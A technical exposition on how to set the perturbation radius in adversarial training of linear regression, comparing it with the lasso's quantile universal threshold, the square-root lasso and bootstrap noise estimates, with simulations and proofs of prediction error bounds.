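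The problem persists when there is a real signal. A linear model with centred inputs and no intercept cannot reproduce the mean of the outcomes, so the residuals stay large and keep the penalty heavy. The diabetes example in the code library by antonior92 standardises the inputs but leaves the outcomes as they are, and a user who copies it will probably get more shrinkage than intended. (In their benchmarks Ribeiro and colleagues seem to have standardised the outcomes too, because models with no predictive power have root-mean-square errors of about 1 there.)

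One can centre the outcomes first or add an intercept that the adversary cannot perturb. With such an intercept, the zero threshold becomes ‖Xᵀ(y − ȳ)‖ / ‖y − ȳ‖₁, where ȳ is the mean outcome. Matching this threshold exactly also requires subtracting its mean from each simulated ε, which raises the radius by only about 0.1% when n = 442, but by 2 or 3% when n = 20.

The shape of the noise affects the radius through the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to its mean absolute value. The numerator of the noise ratio is a sum over many examples, so it is close to normal for most kinds of noise, and its scale depends on the standard deviation. The denominator depends on the mean absolute value. The standard deviation is 1.25 times the mean absolute value for Gaussian noise, 1.15 times for uniform noise and 1.41 times for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. With 10 uncorrelated inputs,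 a radius simulated from Gaussian noise would therefore set all coefficients to zero about 98% of the time if the true noise were uniform and about 88% of the time if it were Laplace. An analyst who expects heavy tails can simulate heavy-tailed noise in step 2.

The computed radius varies between simulations, and it varies more when there are fewer draws. In the diabetes-sized example, the standard error of the ℓ∞ radius is about 5% with 100 draws, 1.6% with 1,000, and 0.5% with 10,000. With 1,000 draws, the true probability of an all-zero fit usually lies between 93.6% and 96.4%. Each draw takes roughly as much computation as one set of predictions, so there is little reason to limit the number of draws.

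### From a single draw to a percentile

The rule has changed since Ribeiro and colleagues first tried it in 2023. On the wheat data, they drew one random vector ξ and set the radius to δ = 0.5‖Xᵀξ‖∞ / ‖ξ‖₁. Their theorem on prediction error requires a radius above 3 times the same ratio computed from the true noise, but they found 3 too conservative in practice and chose 0.5 by experiment.

The 2023 formula gives a much smaller radius than the current default. With 10 uncorrelated inputs and 442 examples, it typically gives about 0.055, a third of the default. At that radius, a pure-noise outcome would give an all-zero fit only about 1% of the time, so the 2023 radius lacks the property that motivates the 95th percentile. With 1,000 inputs, the 2023 radius is about 40% of the default.

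The radius from a single draw also varies widely when there are few inputs. In the diabetes-sized example, the 95th percentile of the ratio is about 2.5 times the 5th, so two analysts with the same data could easily get radii that differ by a factor of two. With 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, the 95th percentile is only about 1.4 times the 5th, because the largest of many random numbers varies less from draw to draw. This may be why one draw was good enough for the wheat data.

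The 2024 version takes the 95th percentile and uses no factor. Ribeiro and colleagues say they left out the factor of 3 because the smaller radius works better in practice. The default thus lies between the 2023 radius and the values the theorem covers.

Readers who implement the rule from the 2024 paper should take the formula from its main text. The appendix prints the denominator as ‖ε‖ without specifying the norm, but the main text uses ‖ε‖₁, as does the zero threshold from which the rule derives. A reader might well take ‖ε‖ to mean the Euclidean norm, which is about √n for standard Gaussian noise, whereas ‖ε‖₁ is about 0.8n. This would make the radius about 0.8√n times too large. In the diabetes-sized example, the ℓ∞ radius would be 2.80 instead of 0.167. The zero threshold is about 1.25 times the largest correlation, so a radius of 2.80 would set every coefficient to zero even if one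 input predicted the outcome perfectly.

### The quantile universal threshold

*Quantile universal threshold* (Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy, 2014) applied the same idea to lasso a decade earlier. It proposed setting the penalty λ by simulating pure noise and taking a quantile of the smallest λ at which all coefficients are zero. The paper writes lasso with half the sum of squared errors, so this smallest λ is ‖Xᵀy‖∞. The procedure draws standard Gaussian outcomes y, computes ‖Xᵀy‖∞ for each draw, takes a high quantile, and multiplies it by the noise level σ.

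Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy generalised a rule from signal processing. When the columns of X are orthogonal and have length one, the sums in Xᵀy are independent normals under pure noise, and the largest of N such sums exceeds σ√(2 log N) with probability roughly 1/√(π log N). Donoho and Johnstone used this value, the universal threshold, to remove noise from signals in 1994. For general X, Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy kept the same probability of exceeding the threshold, with the number of inputs in place of N. This probability falls very slowly as the number of inputs grows, and is still about 21% with 1,000 inputs.

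Giacobino and colleagues then generalized the procedure to any method that sets all coefficients to zero once its penalty reaches some finite threshold, and recommended a fixed level of 5%. The analyst derives this threshold as a function of the outcomes, simulates it under the null model, in which none of the inputs matters, and takes the upper 5% quantile. They cover the lasso and several of its variants, best-subset selection, logistic regression, and the estimation of low-rank matrices, where the threshold is the largest singular value of the noisy matrix. They exclude ridge regression because no finite penalty sets all its coefficients to zero.

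Adversarial training is not in the catalogue, but it meets the definition, and its default radius is exactly the quantile universal threshold at the 5% level. This also holds for ℓ2 attacks, even though ℓ2-adversarial training otherwise resembles ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues appear to have reached the recipe differently, through their bound on prediction error.

| Step | Lasso with the quantile universal threshold | Adversarial training with the default radius |
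|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes | Standard Gaussian noise | Standard Gaussian noise |
| Quantity computed for each draw | ‖Xᵀε‖∞ | ‖Xᵀε‖ / ‖ε‖₁ |
| Chance of a nonzero fit under pure noise | 1/√(π log p) in 2014, 5% from 2015 | 5% |
| Adjustment for the noise level | Multiply by an estimate of σ | None |
| Final model fits | One | One |

The main practical difference is the estimate of σ, which is hard to obtain when inputs outnumber examples. Giacobino and colleagues also handle two complications that the default radius leaves out. If the model has an intercept, they remove the mean from the simulated outcomes. If the inputs are a random sample, they can resample the rows of X for every draw, so that the quantile also reflects variation in the inputs.

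Later work has extended the recipe. *Model selection with lasso-zero* (2018) aims to control the probability of recognising the null model, whereas cross-validation aims at prediction. It also gives a version that does not need σ. *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) sets the penalty at the "detection boundary", the smallest value at which zero is a local minimum with probability at least 1 − α under pure noise. For non-Gaussian outcomes, it transforms the loss according to their assumed distribution.

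#### Evidence on true and false discoveries

There is more evidence about which inputs the lasso version selects than about which inputs adversarial training selects. Diaz Rodriguez and Sardy ran a simulation with 1,600 uncorrelated inputs, between 160 and 1,440 examples, and a varying number of relevant inputs. They checked how often the selected model contained all the relevant inputs, and compared this with the best lasso could do if λ were chosen by someone who knew which inputs were relevant. The quantile universal threshold succeeded almost as often as this ideal choice, and where it succeeded it added few unnecessary inputs. Cross-validation added many more. However, the conditions were favourable because the noise level was known and every relevant coefficient was ten times the noise standard deviation.

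Giacobino and colleagues tested harder cases, with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs. For each method, the next table gives the percentage of relevant inputs that the method selected and, after the slash, the percentage of selected inputs that were irrelevant, both averaged over 100 simulated datasets. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise. The cross-validation here is a cautious variant that allows for the variability of the scores. The last column shows results for the quantile universal threshold applied to the square-root lasso, a version of lasso whose zero threshold is ‖Xᵀy‖∞ / ‖y‖₂.

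| Simulated data | Lasso, cross-validation | Lasso, quantile universal threshold | Square-root lasso, quantile universal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 relevant inputs, signal-to-noise 1 | 70 / 25 | 61 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
| 10 relevant inputs, signal-to-noise 1 | 23 / 27 | 9 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| 10 relevant inputs, signal-to-noise 10 | 76 / 61 | 20 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| 10 relevant inputs, signal-to-noise 1, all inputs correlated at 0.4 | 18 / 79 | 13 / 71 | 2 / 25 |

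With uncorrelated inputs, the threshold kept false discoveries at or below 2%, but it missed most of the relevant inputs unless there were only two. In the third row, where the signal was strong, the threshold found a fifth of the relevant inputs and cross-validation found three quarters. The threshold's predictions were also clearly worse there, even after a least-squares refit of the selected inputs, but they were slightly or much better in the other three rows.

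With correlated inputs, the threshold no longer protected against false discoveries, and 71% of the inputs that lasso selected were irrelevant. This is consistent with the 5% level, because Giacobino and colleagues prove that the threshold controls false discoveries only in the weak sense, that is, when no input matters. Once some inputs matter, every input correlated with them carries part of the signal.

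The last column is probably the best guide to ℓ∞-adversarial training. The zero thresholds of both methods divide by a measure of the size of the outcomes, which contain signal as well as noise. A stronger signal therefore raises the denominator along with the numerator, which Giacobino and colleagues suggest as a reason for the square-root lasso's low detection rate. The same applies to the default radius. With 100 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, every coefficient stays at zero until some input has a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome. Ten equally strong inputs that together explain ten elevenths of the variance would each have a correlation of only about 0.3.

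We don't know how adversarial training would score in these simulations. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues left its variable-selection properties to future work, and their experiments with the default radius measured prediction error, not discoveries.

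## Why does the rule not need the noise level?

The noise ratio, ‖Xᵀε‖ / ‖ε‖₁, doesn't depend on the overall size of the noise. Multiplying every entry of ε by a nonzero constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by |c|, whatever the attack norm, so |c| cancels. An analyst can therefore simulate noise with standard deviation 1 and get the right radius for noise with any standard deviation σ. Statisticians call a quantity pivotal when its distribution doesn't depend on unknown parameters such as σ.

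For lasso, the corresponding quantity is proportional to σ because it has no denominator that could cancel σ. The penalty λ has to be at least 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/n to suppress chance correlations. *Estimating the Lasso's Effective Noise* (Lederer and Vogt, 2020) calls this bound the effective noise. It is the zero threshold of lasso with ε in place of y.

In the four-point example of the previous section, the ℓ∞ noise ratio is 2.0/2.6 ≈ 0.77 and the effective noise is 2 × 2.0/4 = 1. Doubling ε leaves the noise ratio at 4.0/5.2 ≈ 0.77 but raises the effective noise to 2.

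### Doubling the noise

The next table shows the same comparison for a dataset with 442 examples and 10 uncorrelated, standardised inputs, using the normal approximation from the previous section.

| Quantity | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty λ (95th percentile of the effective noise) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Default ℓ∞ radius δ | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mean absolute noise | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2δ × mean absolute noise | 0.27 | 0.53 |

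An analyst who keeps λ at 0.27 when σ is 2 will overfit. If the outcomes are pure noise, the probability that lasso sets every coefficient to zero falls from 95% to about 17%. If σ is 0.5, the same λ is twice as large as needed and shrinks real effects too much.

The last row of the table shows why δ can stay the same when the noise level changes. In the expanded adversarial objective, the term linear in δ works like a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2δ times the mean absolute residual. When the noise doubles, the residuals roughly double, so λ also roughly doubles without any change in δ. Adversarial training thus estimates the noise level from the fit.

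The units reflect this difference, since δ has the units of the inputs and λ has the units of the inputs times those of the outcomes. Recording the outcomes in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the right λ by 1,000 but does not change the right δ.

However, the noise level cancels only if it is the same for every example. If some examples are noisier than others, the simulated percentile can be wrong. Suppose there is one normally distributed input, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the input's absolute value, so that the most extreme inputs have the noisiest outcomes. The noise ratio is then about 2.2 times as variable as in the simulation. With the default radius, a pure-noise outcome would give a nonzero coefficient about 37% of the time instead of 5%.

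### The square-root lasso

Adversarial training was not the first method with this property. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, designed a version of lasso specifically to make the penalty pivotal. It minimises

√((1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²) + λ‖β‖₁

The only change from lasso is the square root over the training error. (Belloni and colleagues write λ/n for the penalty; the formulas here are converted.)

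To see what the root does, consider the slope of the first term at the true coefficients, where the residuals are exactly ε. For lasso, the slope of the training error is −2Xᵀε/n, which grows with σ. Taking the root divides this slope by twice the root-mean-square residual, which gives

−Xᵀε / (√n‖ε‖₂)

σ cancels here, as it does in the noise ratio. The penalty must be at least the largest absolute value in this vector, or fitting noise can reduce the model's objective. If no input affects the output, this is also the condition for all coefficients to be zero.

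Belloni and colleagues give two recipes for λ, both with a confidence level of 95% and a safety factor of 1.1:

- **Simulated quantile:** draw standard Gaussian noise many times, take the 95th percentile of ‖Xᵀε‖∞ / (√n‖ε‖₂), and multiply by 1.1.
- **Normal quantile:** set λ = 1.1 · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/(2p)) / √n, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Both recipes assume that the squares in each column of X average 1.

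The second recipe is a formula that splits the 5% error probability equally among the p inputs and the two signs. With n = 442 and p = 10, the normal quantile is 2.81 and λ is about 0.147. Simulation gives nearly the same value if the inputs are uncorrelated. If the ten inputs are copies of one another, simulation gives about 0.103, while the formula still gives 0.147 because it ignores correlation. Belloni and colleagues recommend simulation for this reason, though the formula is easier to compute.

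The simulated recipe is almost the same as the default radius. Apart from the safety factor, they differ only in that the simulated recipe divides by √n‖ε‖₂ and the default divides by ‖ε‖₁. For Gaussian noise, the default radius is about 1.25 times as large (0.167 against 0.133 in this example).

The choice of denominator matters more when the noise isn't Gaussian. In large samples, ‖Xᵀε‖∞ and ‖ε‖₂ both scale with the standard deviation of the noise, so their ratio doesn't depend on the noise's shape or scale. The square-root lasso would therefore stay close to its nominal level under Laplace noise, where the default radius gives an all-zero fit only about 88% of the time. For small samples where the noise may have heavy tails, Belloni and colleagues suggest simulating from several distributions, such as the normal and Student's t with 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, and using the largest quantile.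 The same precaution would work for δ.

#### The cost of a built-in noise estimate

Both methods estimate the noise level from residuals, which also contain any signal the model has not fit. The effect is easy to calculate for the square-root lasso, because its solution is also a lasso solution with a penalty of 2λ times the root-mean-square residual. Any signal left in the residuals makes both the root-mean-square residual and the penalty too large.

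Belloni and colleagues measured this in simulations with 100 examples, 500 correlated inputs and five relevant inputs, each with a coefficient of 1. They varied σ from 0.25 to 3 and gave the ordinary lasso its true value. The root-mean-square residual of the square-root lasso averaged 1.18 to 1.22 times σ, so its penalty was about a fifth too heavy. Its predictions were still comparable to the ordinary lasso's over a wide range of noise levels, and replacing normal noise with Student's t noise barely changed the results. Refitting the selected inputs by least squares, which removes the shrinkage, gave substantially better predictions than either method.

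Feedback is also a risk, because a heavier penalty leaves more signal in the residuals, which makes the penalty heavier again. The error guarantee for the square-root lasso therefore needs an extra condition, which Belloni and colleagues attribute to not knowing σ. If s inputs are relevant, λ√s must stay below a limit that depends on the correlations between inputs. They call this condition very mild, which is true in large samples with few relevant inputs. In their own simulations, however, λ√s is about 0.96, which exceeds the limit of roughly 0.65 or less set by the correlations. The method worked well there without the guarantee, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

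We have less evidence about the size of this bias in adversarial training. In their 2023 wheat experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also fitted the square-root lasso, with λ = 0.1‖Xᵀξ‖∞ / ‖ξ‖₂ for a random noise vector ξ. Because this formula lacks the √n in the denominator, its factor of 0.1 can't be compared directly with the 0.5 they used for adversarial training. With 252 or more training examples and the objective as they define it, the penalty is at least 1.6 times its simulated noise level, while the adversarial radius was half of its corresponding level. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about which method copes better with unknown noise when both follow the same rule.

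### Bounded rows and bounded columns

The two methods are also related through robust regression, which protects a linear model against errors in the inputs. It adds a disturbance matrix Δ, of the same shape as X, and solves

min over β of max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂

with Δ restricted to some set. Ribeiro and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is adversarial training if each row of Δ has size at most δ in the attack norm. Row i affects only residual i, so the worst case is the one computed earlier, with every absolute residual increased by δ‖β‖∗. The objective is the square root of a sum instead of an average of squares, but the same β minimises both.

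Bounding the columns gives the square-root lasso, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2008. Suppose each column of Δ has Euclidean length at most c. The disturbance changes the vector of residuals by a sum of columns, each multiplied by its coefficient, so the total change has length at most c‖β‖₁. The adversary achieves this maximum by pointing every column along the residual vector, with signs chosen so that the changes add up. The worst-case length is

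‖y − Xβ‖₂ + c‖β‖₁

Dividing by √n gives the square-root lasso with λ = c/√n. (Ribeiro and colleagues state the result with λ equal to the column bound, which omits the √n that their definition of the objective requires.)

In the diabetes data, a row is one patient and a column is one measurement across all patients. A row bound gives the adversary the same allowance for every patient, while a column bound gives it an allowance for each measurement, which it can divide among patients in any way. At λ = 0.147 and n = 442, the column bound is about 3.1. The adversary can then change every patient's standardised blood pressure by 0.147, or change one patient's by about 3.1 and leave the others unchanged.

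The worst column disturbance is concentrated on the patients whom the model already predicts badly. Suppose the model has one input with a coefficient of 1, and two patients have residuals of 0 and 5. Under a row bound of 1, the absolute residuals become 1 and 6. A column bound of √2 also allows a shift of 1 for each patient, but the adversary does more damage by shifting only the second patient by √2, which gives residuals of 0 and about 6.41.

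Adversarial training therefore adds a penalty for every example, including those that the model fits perfectly. This creates a kink wherever a single residual is zero, which is why the coefficients can pause there. The first term of the square-root lasso has a kink only where all the residuals are zero together.

The row bound is the more natural description if any record might be slightly wrong, and the column bound is more natural if one measurement could be badly wrong for a few people. Neither description gives a way to choose the bound from noise statistics, because the noise ε is in the outcomes while Δ changes the inputs. A radius large enough to suppress the noise may be much larger or smaller than the actual errors in the inputs.

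### Estimating the noise level instead

An analyst who prefers ordinary lasso has to find σ or the effective noise some other way. The simplest way is to guess an upper bound for σ, but Belloni and colleagues found that using conservative bounds directly didn't produce good lasso fits. A better option is to fit a pilot lasso with the guessed bound, estimate σ from its residuals, and fit again with that estimate. This takes only one extra fit, but the theory requires more data the further the guess is above the true σ.

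Another option, known as the scaled lasso, estimates σ jointly with the coefficients by minimising

(1/(2nσ)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + σ/2 + λ‖β‖₁

over both β and σ. For fixed σ this is a lasso with penalty 2σλ. For fixed β the best σ is the root-mean-square residual, and substituting it gives exactly the square-root lasso objective. One can therefore solve the problem by alternating between lasso fits and updates of σ, at the cost of several fits. The coefficients are those of the square-root lasso, so joint estimation inherits its bias.

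Lederer and Vogt avoid σ altogether and estimate the 95th percentile of the effective noise with a bootstrap, a method that generates artificial noise from the data:

1. Fit lasso with a candidate λ and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by its own draw from the standard normal distribution, and compute the effective noise with the resulting vector in place of ε.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and take the 95th percentile.
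4. Repeat the first three steps over a grid of candidates, up to the λ at which all coefficients are zero. Choose the smallest λ such that, from there upwards, the percentile never exceeds the candidate.

If λ is too large, the residuals contain leftover signal and the percentile is too high. But the percentile rises more slowly than λ, so it stays below λ when λ is above the right value. Near the right value, lasso predicts well, the residuals resemble the true noise, and the percentile is about equal to λ. Using a single preliminary λ would avoid the grid, but the result would then depend on how good that λ was.

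The bootstrap does not assume that the noise is Gaussian or equally large for every example, because each artificial value keeps the scale of the residual it came from. It therefore handles unequal noise, for which the default radius can be wrong. Lederer and Vogt prove that, with probability approaching 95%, the chosen λ lies between two quantiles of the effective noise that both approach the 95th percentile as n grows. The proof requires independent examples, bounded inputs, noise with slightly more than four finite moments, and true coefficients whose ℓ1 norm grows more slowly than √n. It does not specify its constants, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a particular dataset.

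The bootstrap's main drawback is the computation it requires. With 100 candidates and 1,000 draws for each, it needs 100 lasso fits and 100,000 products with Xᵀ, while the default radius needs one fit and 1,000 products. Starting each fit from the previous solution makes the grid much faster to compute, and the draws can run in parallel. The resulting λ also depends on the outcomes, so the analyst must recompute it for each new outcome, whereas one default radius works for every outcome measured on the same inputs.

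An analyst could bootstrap the noise ratio in the same way, using residuals from an adversarially trained model. This would allow for unequal noise, but the radius would no longer depend on the inputs alone.

### Does minimising a sum of squares help?

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that adversarial training does not need the noise level and, unlike the square-root lasso, still minimises a sum of squared terms. In 2024, Ribeiro and colleagues added that their specialised solvers give adversarial training a practical advantage in problems with many inputs.

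The square root seems to add little computing time. Belloni and colleagues timed lasso and the square-root lasso with three kinds of solver, averaging over 100 simulated datasets. With 400 examples and 2,000 inputs, a solver that updates one coefficient at a time took 2.63 seconds for lasso and 2.69 for the square-root lasso. An interior-point solver took 109 seconds for lasso and 63 for the square-root lasso. The square-root lasso's largest disadvantage was on the smallest problem, where updating one coefficient at a time took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.22 for lasso.

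A sum of squares doesn't make adversarial training easy to solve, because each squared term contains an absolute residual and a norm, both of which have kinks. On the full wheat data, the general-purpose solver CVXPY did not finish within a day, while the specialised solver of Ribeiro and colleagues took less than five minutes. Their timings compare the solver only with CVXPY and cross-validated lasso, so they don't show that it is faster than a good square-root lasso solver.

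The specialised solver's repeated ridge regressions rely on the sum of squares, because each squared term becomes a weighted sum of squared residuals and coefficients. Repeated ridge regressions also work for the square-root lasso, because the joint objective above already replaces the root with squared residuals divided by σ, and one can replace each |βⱼ| with a weighted square in the same way.

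A sum over examples also suits algorithms that process a few examples at a time, since each example contributes its own term. The square-root lasso lacks this structure in its original form but has it in the joint form, which adds one variable, σ. The advantage is therefore mostly convenience, and it is likely to matter more to someone adapting existing adversarial training software than to someone fitting a linear model of moderate size.

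## What prediction error does the radius guarantee?

For ℓ∞-adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that a large enough radius limits the in-sample prediction error, which is the mean squared difference between fitted and true noiseless outcomes at the training inputs. If δ is more than 3 times the noise ratio of the actual noise, ‖Xᵀε‖∞ / ‖ε‖₁, then

(1/n)‖X(β̂ − β*)‖₂² ≤ 8δ‖β*‖₁ · (‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β*‖₁)

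From here on, β̂ denotes the coefficients that adversarial training fits, whether or not they interpolate the data. The bound grows with δ, so the smallest radius that satisfies the condition gives the best guarantee.

The theorem holds for every ε that meets the condition, whatever produced it. Probability comes in only because the analyst has to choose δ without seeing ε. The analyst doesn't know ‖β*‖₁ either, so can't compute the bound for a real dataset. The bound is useful for showing how the error scales with the radius, the noise and the size of the true coefficients.

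### How the proof works

Let d = β̂ − β* be the error in the coefficients, a = ‖ε‖₁/n the mean absolute noise, r the mean absolute residual of the fitted model, and u = ‖Xd‖₂/√n the square root of the in-sample error.

The proof starts from the optimality condition. At the minimum, zero is a subgradient of the objective, so there are slopes z (one per absolute residual, each between −1 and 1) and w (for the ℓ1 norm at β̂) with

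(1/n)Xᵀ(Xβ̂ − y) + (δ‖β̂‖₁/n)Xᵀz + δ(r + δ‖β̂‖₁)w = 0

Taking the dot product with d, and using Xβ̂ − y = Xd − ε, gives

u² = (1/n)εᵀXd − (δ‖β̂‖₁/n)zᵀXd − δ(r + δ‖β̂‖₁)wᵀd

The right-hand side has three terms, and each has a simple upper bound.

- By Hölder's inequality, εᵀXd is at most ‖Xᵀε‖∞‖d‖₁. The condition on δ makes the first term at most (δa/3)‖d‖₁. This is the only place where the proof uses the factor 3.
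- The slopes z satisfy −zᵀXd/n ≤ a − r.
- The slopes w satisfy −wᵀd ≤ ‖β*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁.

Together these give

u² ≤ (δa/3)‖d‖₁ + δ‖β̂‖₁(a − 2r) + δr‖β*‖₁ + δ²‖β̂‖₁(‖β*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁)

The mean absolute residual r is still unknown, but it lies between a − u and a + u. Ribeiro and colleagues first weaken 2r to (3/2)r and then substitute these limits. With ‖d‖₁ ≤ ‖β*‖₁ + ‖β̂‖₁, the result is a quadratic inequality, u² ≤ bu + c, where

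b = δ(‖β*‖₁ + (3/2)‖β̂‖₁)

c = δa((4/3)‖β*‖₁ − (1/6)‖β̂‖₁) + δ²‖β̂‖₁(‖β*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁)

A real number u can satisfy the quadratic inequality only if b² + 4c ≥ 0. If ‖β̂‖₁ were more than 8‖β*‖₁, the parts of b² + 4c proportional to a and to δ² would both be negative. Hence ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 8‖β*‖₁. The quadratic inequality also implies u² ≤ b² + 2c, and substituting the bound on ‖β̂‖₁ gives the theorem.

The 8 at the front of the bound is larger than necessary because, in the last step, Ribeiro and colleagues replace ‖d‖₁ with 9‖β*‖₁ and drop a negative term. Keeping the expression for c above would give 8/3 instead.

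### The radius for Gaussian noise, and the lasso bound

To turn the theorem into a rate, suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and that no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value. Each column of X then has length at most M√n, so each entry of Xᵀε/n is normal with standard deviation at most Mσ/√n. The largest of p such entries satisfies

‖Xᵀε‖∞/n ≤ Mσ√(2 log(p/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2γ. The mean absolute noise is close to √(2/π)·σ. In the ratio of the two σ cancels, as the previous section explained, and what remains is a constant times M√(log p / n). A radius of this order therefore meets the condition with high probability. For a fixed ‖β*‖₁, the in-sample error is then at most of order Mσ√(log p / n). Halving the bound takes about four times as many examples, while going from 10 inputs to 1,000 raises it by a factor of only about 1.7.

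The formula with M is meant for theory. In a dataset of 442 examples and 10 roughly normal, standardised inputs, M, the largest entry, is likely to be between 3 and 4. But the proof uses only the column lengths, and every column has a root mean square of 1, so M can be replaced with 1. Simulating the noise ratio is tighter still because it avoids the inequalities.

For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues quote a standard result for lasso. If λ is more than 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, the in-sample error is at most 8λ‖β*‖₁, and without further assumptions on X nobody can improve on this rate. At the smallest parameter that each theorem allows, the leading terms are identical:

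| | Smallest parameter | Leading term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | λ = 3‖Xᵀε‖∞ / n | 24‖Xᵀε‖∞‖β*‖₁ / n |
| ℓ∞-adversarial training | δ = 3‖Xᵀε‖∞ / ‖ε‖₁ | 24‖Xᵀε‖∞‖β*‖₁ / n |

The error bound for adversarial training has an additional term, 80δ²‖β*‖₁², which comes from the part of the penalty that is quadratic in the coefficients. This term shrinks like 1/n, so it matters mainly in small samples.

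The theorem also implies that, in large samples, 3 times the noise ratio is above the interpolation threshold. At a radius below that threshold, the model reproduces the noise, so its in-sample error is the mean squared noise, about σ². That error does not shrink as n grows, but the theorem's bound does, so for large n the model cannot interpolate at any radius that satisfies the theorem.

### How much of the factor 3 is necessary?

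The default radius leaves out the factor 3, so an analyst would have to triple it to meet the theorem's condition with 95% probability. With 442 examples and 10 uncorrelated inputs, that raises δ from 0.167 to about 0.50. At 0.50, every coefficient is zero unless some input has a correlation of at least 0.40 with the outcome. The model would leave out an input with a correlation of 0.3, even though a correlation that large is more than six standard errors from zero in a sample of this size.

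The guarantee at this radius is also uninformative. With standardised inputs, a model with all coefficients zero has an in-sample error of at most ‖β*‖₁². The second term of the bound is 80δ²‖β*‖₁², so the bound can be smaller than ‖β*‖₁² only if δ is below about 0.11. At three times the default radius, this requires about 8,900 examples with 10 uncorrelated inputs and about 18,600 examples with 1,000 uncorrelated inputs.

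How far could the factor fall? Ribeiro and colleagues remark in the proof that the number 3/2 is arbitrary and that other values between 1 and 2 should work. They don't pursue this, but the proof can be read with a general factor K in place of 3 and a general number t in place of 3/2. The first part of c then becomes

δa((1 + 1/K)‖β*‖₁ − (t − 1 − 1/K)‖β̂‖₁)

The argument works only if this is negative when ‖β̂‖₁ is large, which requires t > 1 + 1/K, and the δ² part of b² + 4c is also negative, which requires t < 2. Some t satisfies both conditions whenever K > 1, so any factor above 1 appears to be enough. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, use a factor of 2, with t = 5/3.

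The drawback is a weaker limit on ‖β̂‖₁. The next table gives this limit for the best choice of t, and the probability that the default radius is at least K times the actual noise ratio. The probabilities are for Gaussian noise and 10 uncorrelated inputs, using the same normal approximation as before.

| Factor K | Limit on ‖β̂‖₁ / ‖β*‖₁ | Probability that the default radius reaches K |
|---|---|---|
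| 3 | 5.1 | 1% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 53% |
| 1.1 | 43 | 90% |

By construction, the default radius exceeds the noise ratio with probability 95%. On this reading, some version of the bound holds for 95% of noise vectors, with constants that depend on how far the radius exceeds the ratio. This margin shrinks with more inputs because the noise ratio varies less. With 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, the default radius is at least 1.1 times the noise ratio about 79% of the time and almost never 1.5 times or more.

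A smaller factor K reduces the bound's leading term but increases the constant on its δ² term. At the smallest radius allowed, the leading term is 2(K + 1)‖Xᵀε‖∞‖β*‖₁/n, so lowering K from 3 to 1.1 reduces its coefficient from 8 to 4.2. The same change raises the constant on δ²‖β*‖₁² from about 40 to about 3,600. Since the δ² term shrinks faster as the sample grows, a small factor gives the better guarantee in large samples. This fits the finding of Ribeiro and colleagues that 3 is too conservative in practice, though it doesn't prove that the default is the best choice.

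At K = 1, the two conditions on t contradict each other, so the argument fails. It can't account for the 2023 wheat experiment, which used a factor of 0.5.

### Data without noise

If ε is zero, the noise ratio is 0/0, but the proof requires only 3‖Xᵀε‖∞ ≤ δ‖ε‖₁, which holds for every radius. The bound becomes 80δ²‖β*‖₁². It is positive for every positive δ, which suggests that adversarial training always distorts the coefficients a little.

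It often doesn't. Let κ be the smallest mean of |xᵢᵀv| over all vectors v with ‖v‖₁ = 1. This number is positive whenever the columns of X are linearly independent, and it is large when no combination of inputs nearly cancels out. Without noise, the residuals at any β are xᵢᵀ(β* − β). The square root of the objective is therefore at least

κ‖β − β*‖₁ + δ‖β‖₁ ≥ δ‖β*‖₁ + (κ − δ)‖β − β*‖₁

If δ is below κ, the right-hand side is smallest at β = β*, where the objective equals it, so adversarial training recovers the true coefficients exactly.

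In the earlier example with four data points and inputs (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), κ = 1/2. If the true coefficients are (1, 0) and δ is 0.4, adversarial training recovers them exactly, so the prediction error is zero, while the bound is 12.8. Lasso would shrink the first coefficient to 1 − λ/2 on these data. The two fits differ because the adversarial objective has kinks that hold residuals at zero.

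When there are more inputs than examples, κ is zero because some combination of inputs cancels out at every training point. The interpolation theorem applies instead, so adversarial training with a radius below the threshold returns the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. This fit equals β* if β* has few enough nonzero entries and the inputs are not too strongly correlated.

A small amount of noise changes this result only slightly, at least in the simplest case, which has a single normal input with variance 1, a true coefficient b, and unlimited data. Minimising the expected adversarial loss for normal data, given earlier, shows that for small δ the fitted coefficient is too small by between 0.80δσ and 1.25δσ, even if b is very large. The prediction error is then at most about 1.6δ²σ², which goes to zero as the noise does. The theorem's term 80δ²b² does not go to zero with the noise, so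 the bound's dependence on the size of the coefficients seems to come from the method of proof.

### A faster rate for sparse coefficients

If only s of the coefficients are nonzero, Xie and Huo obtain an error of order s log p / n in place of √(log p / n). The extra assumption they need is the restricted eigenvalue condition. It requires a number γ > 0 such that

‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ γ‖v‖₂

for every vector v that is concentrated on a few inputs. "Concentrated" means that for some set S of at most s inputs, the absolute entries of v outside S add up to at most 3 times those inside S. The condition can't cover all vectors when p > n, because some nonzero v then has Xv = 0. It says that no such vector is concentrated on a few inputs, so two different coefficient vectors that give the same predictions must differ on more than s inputs.

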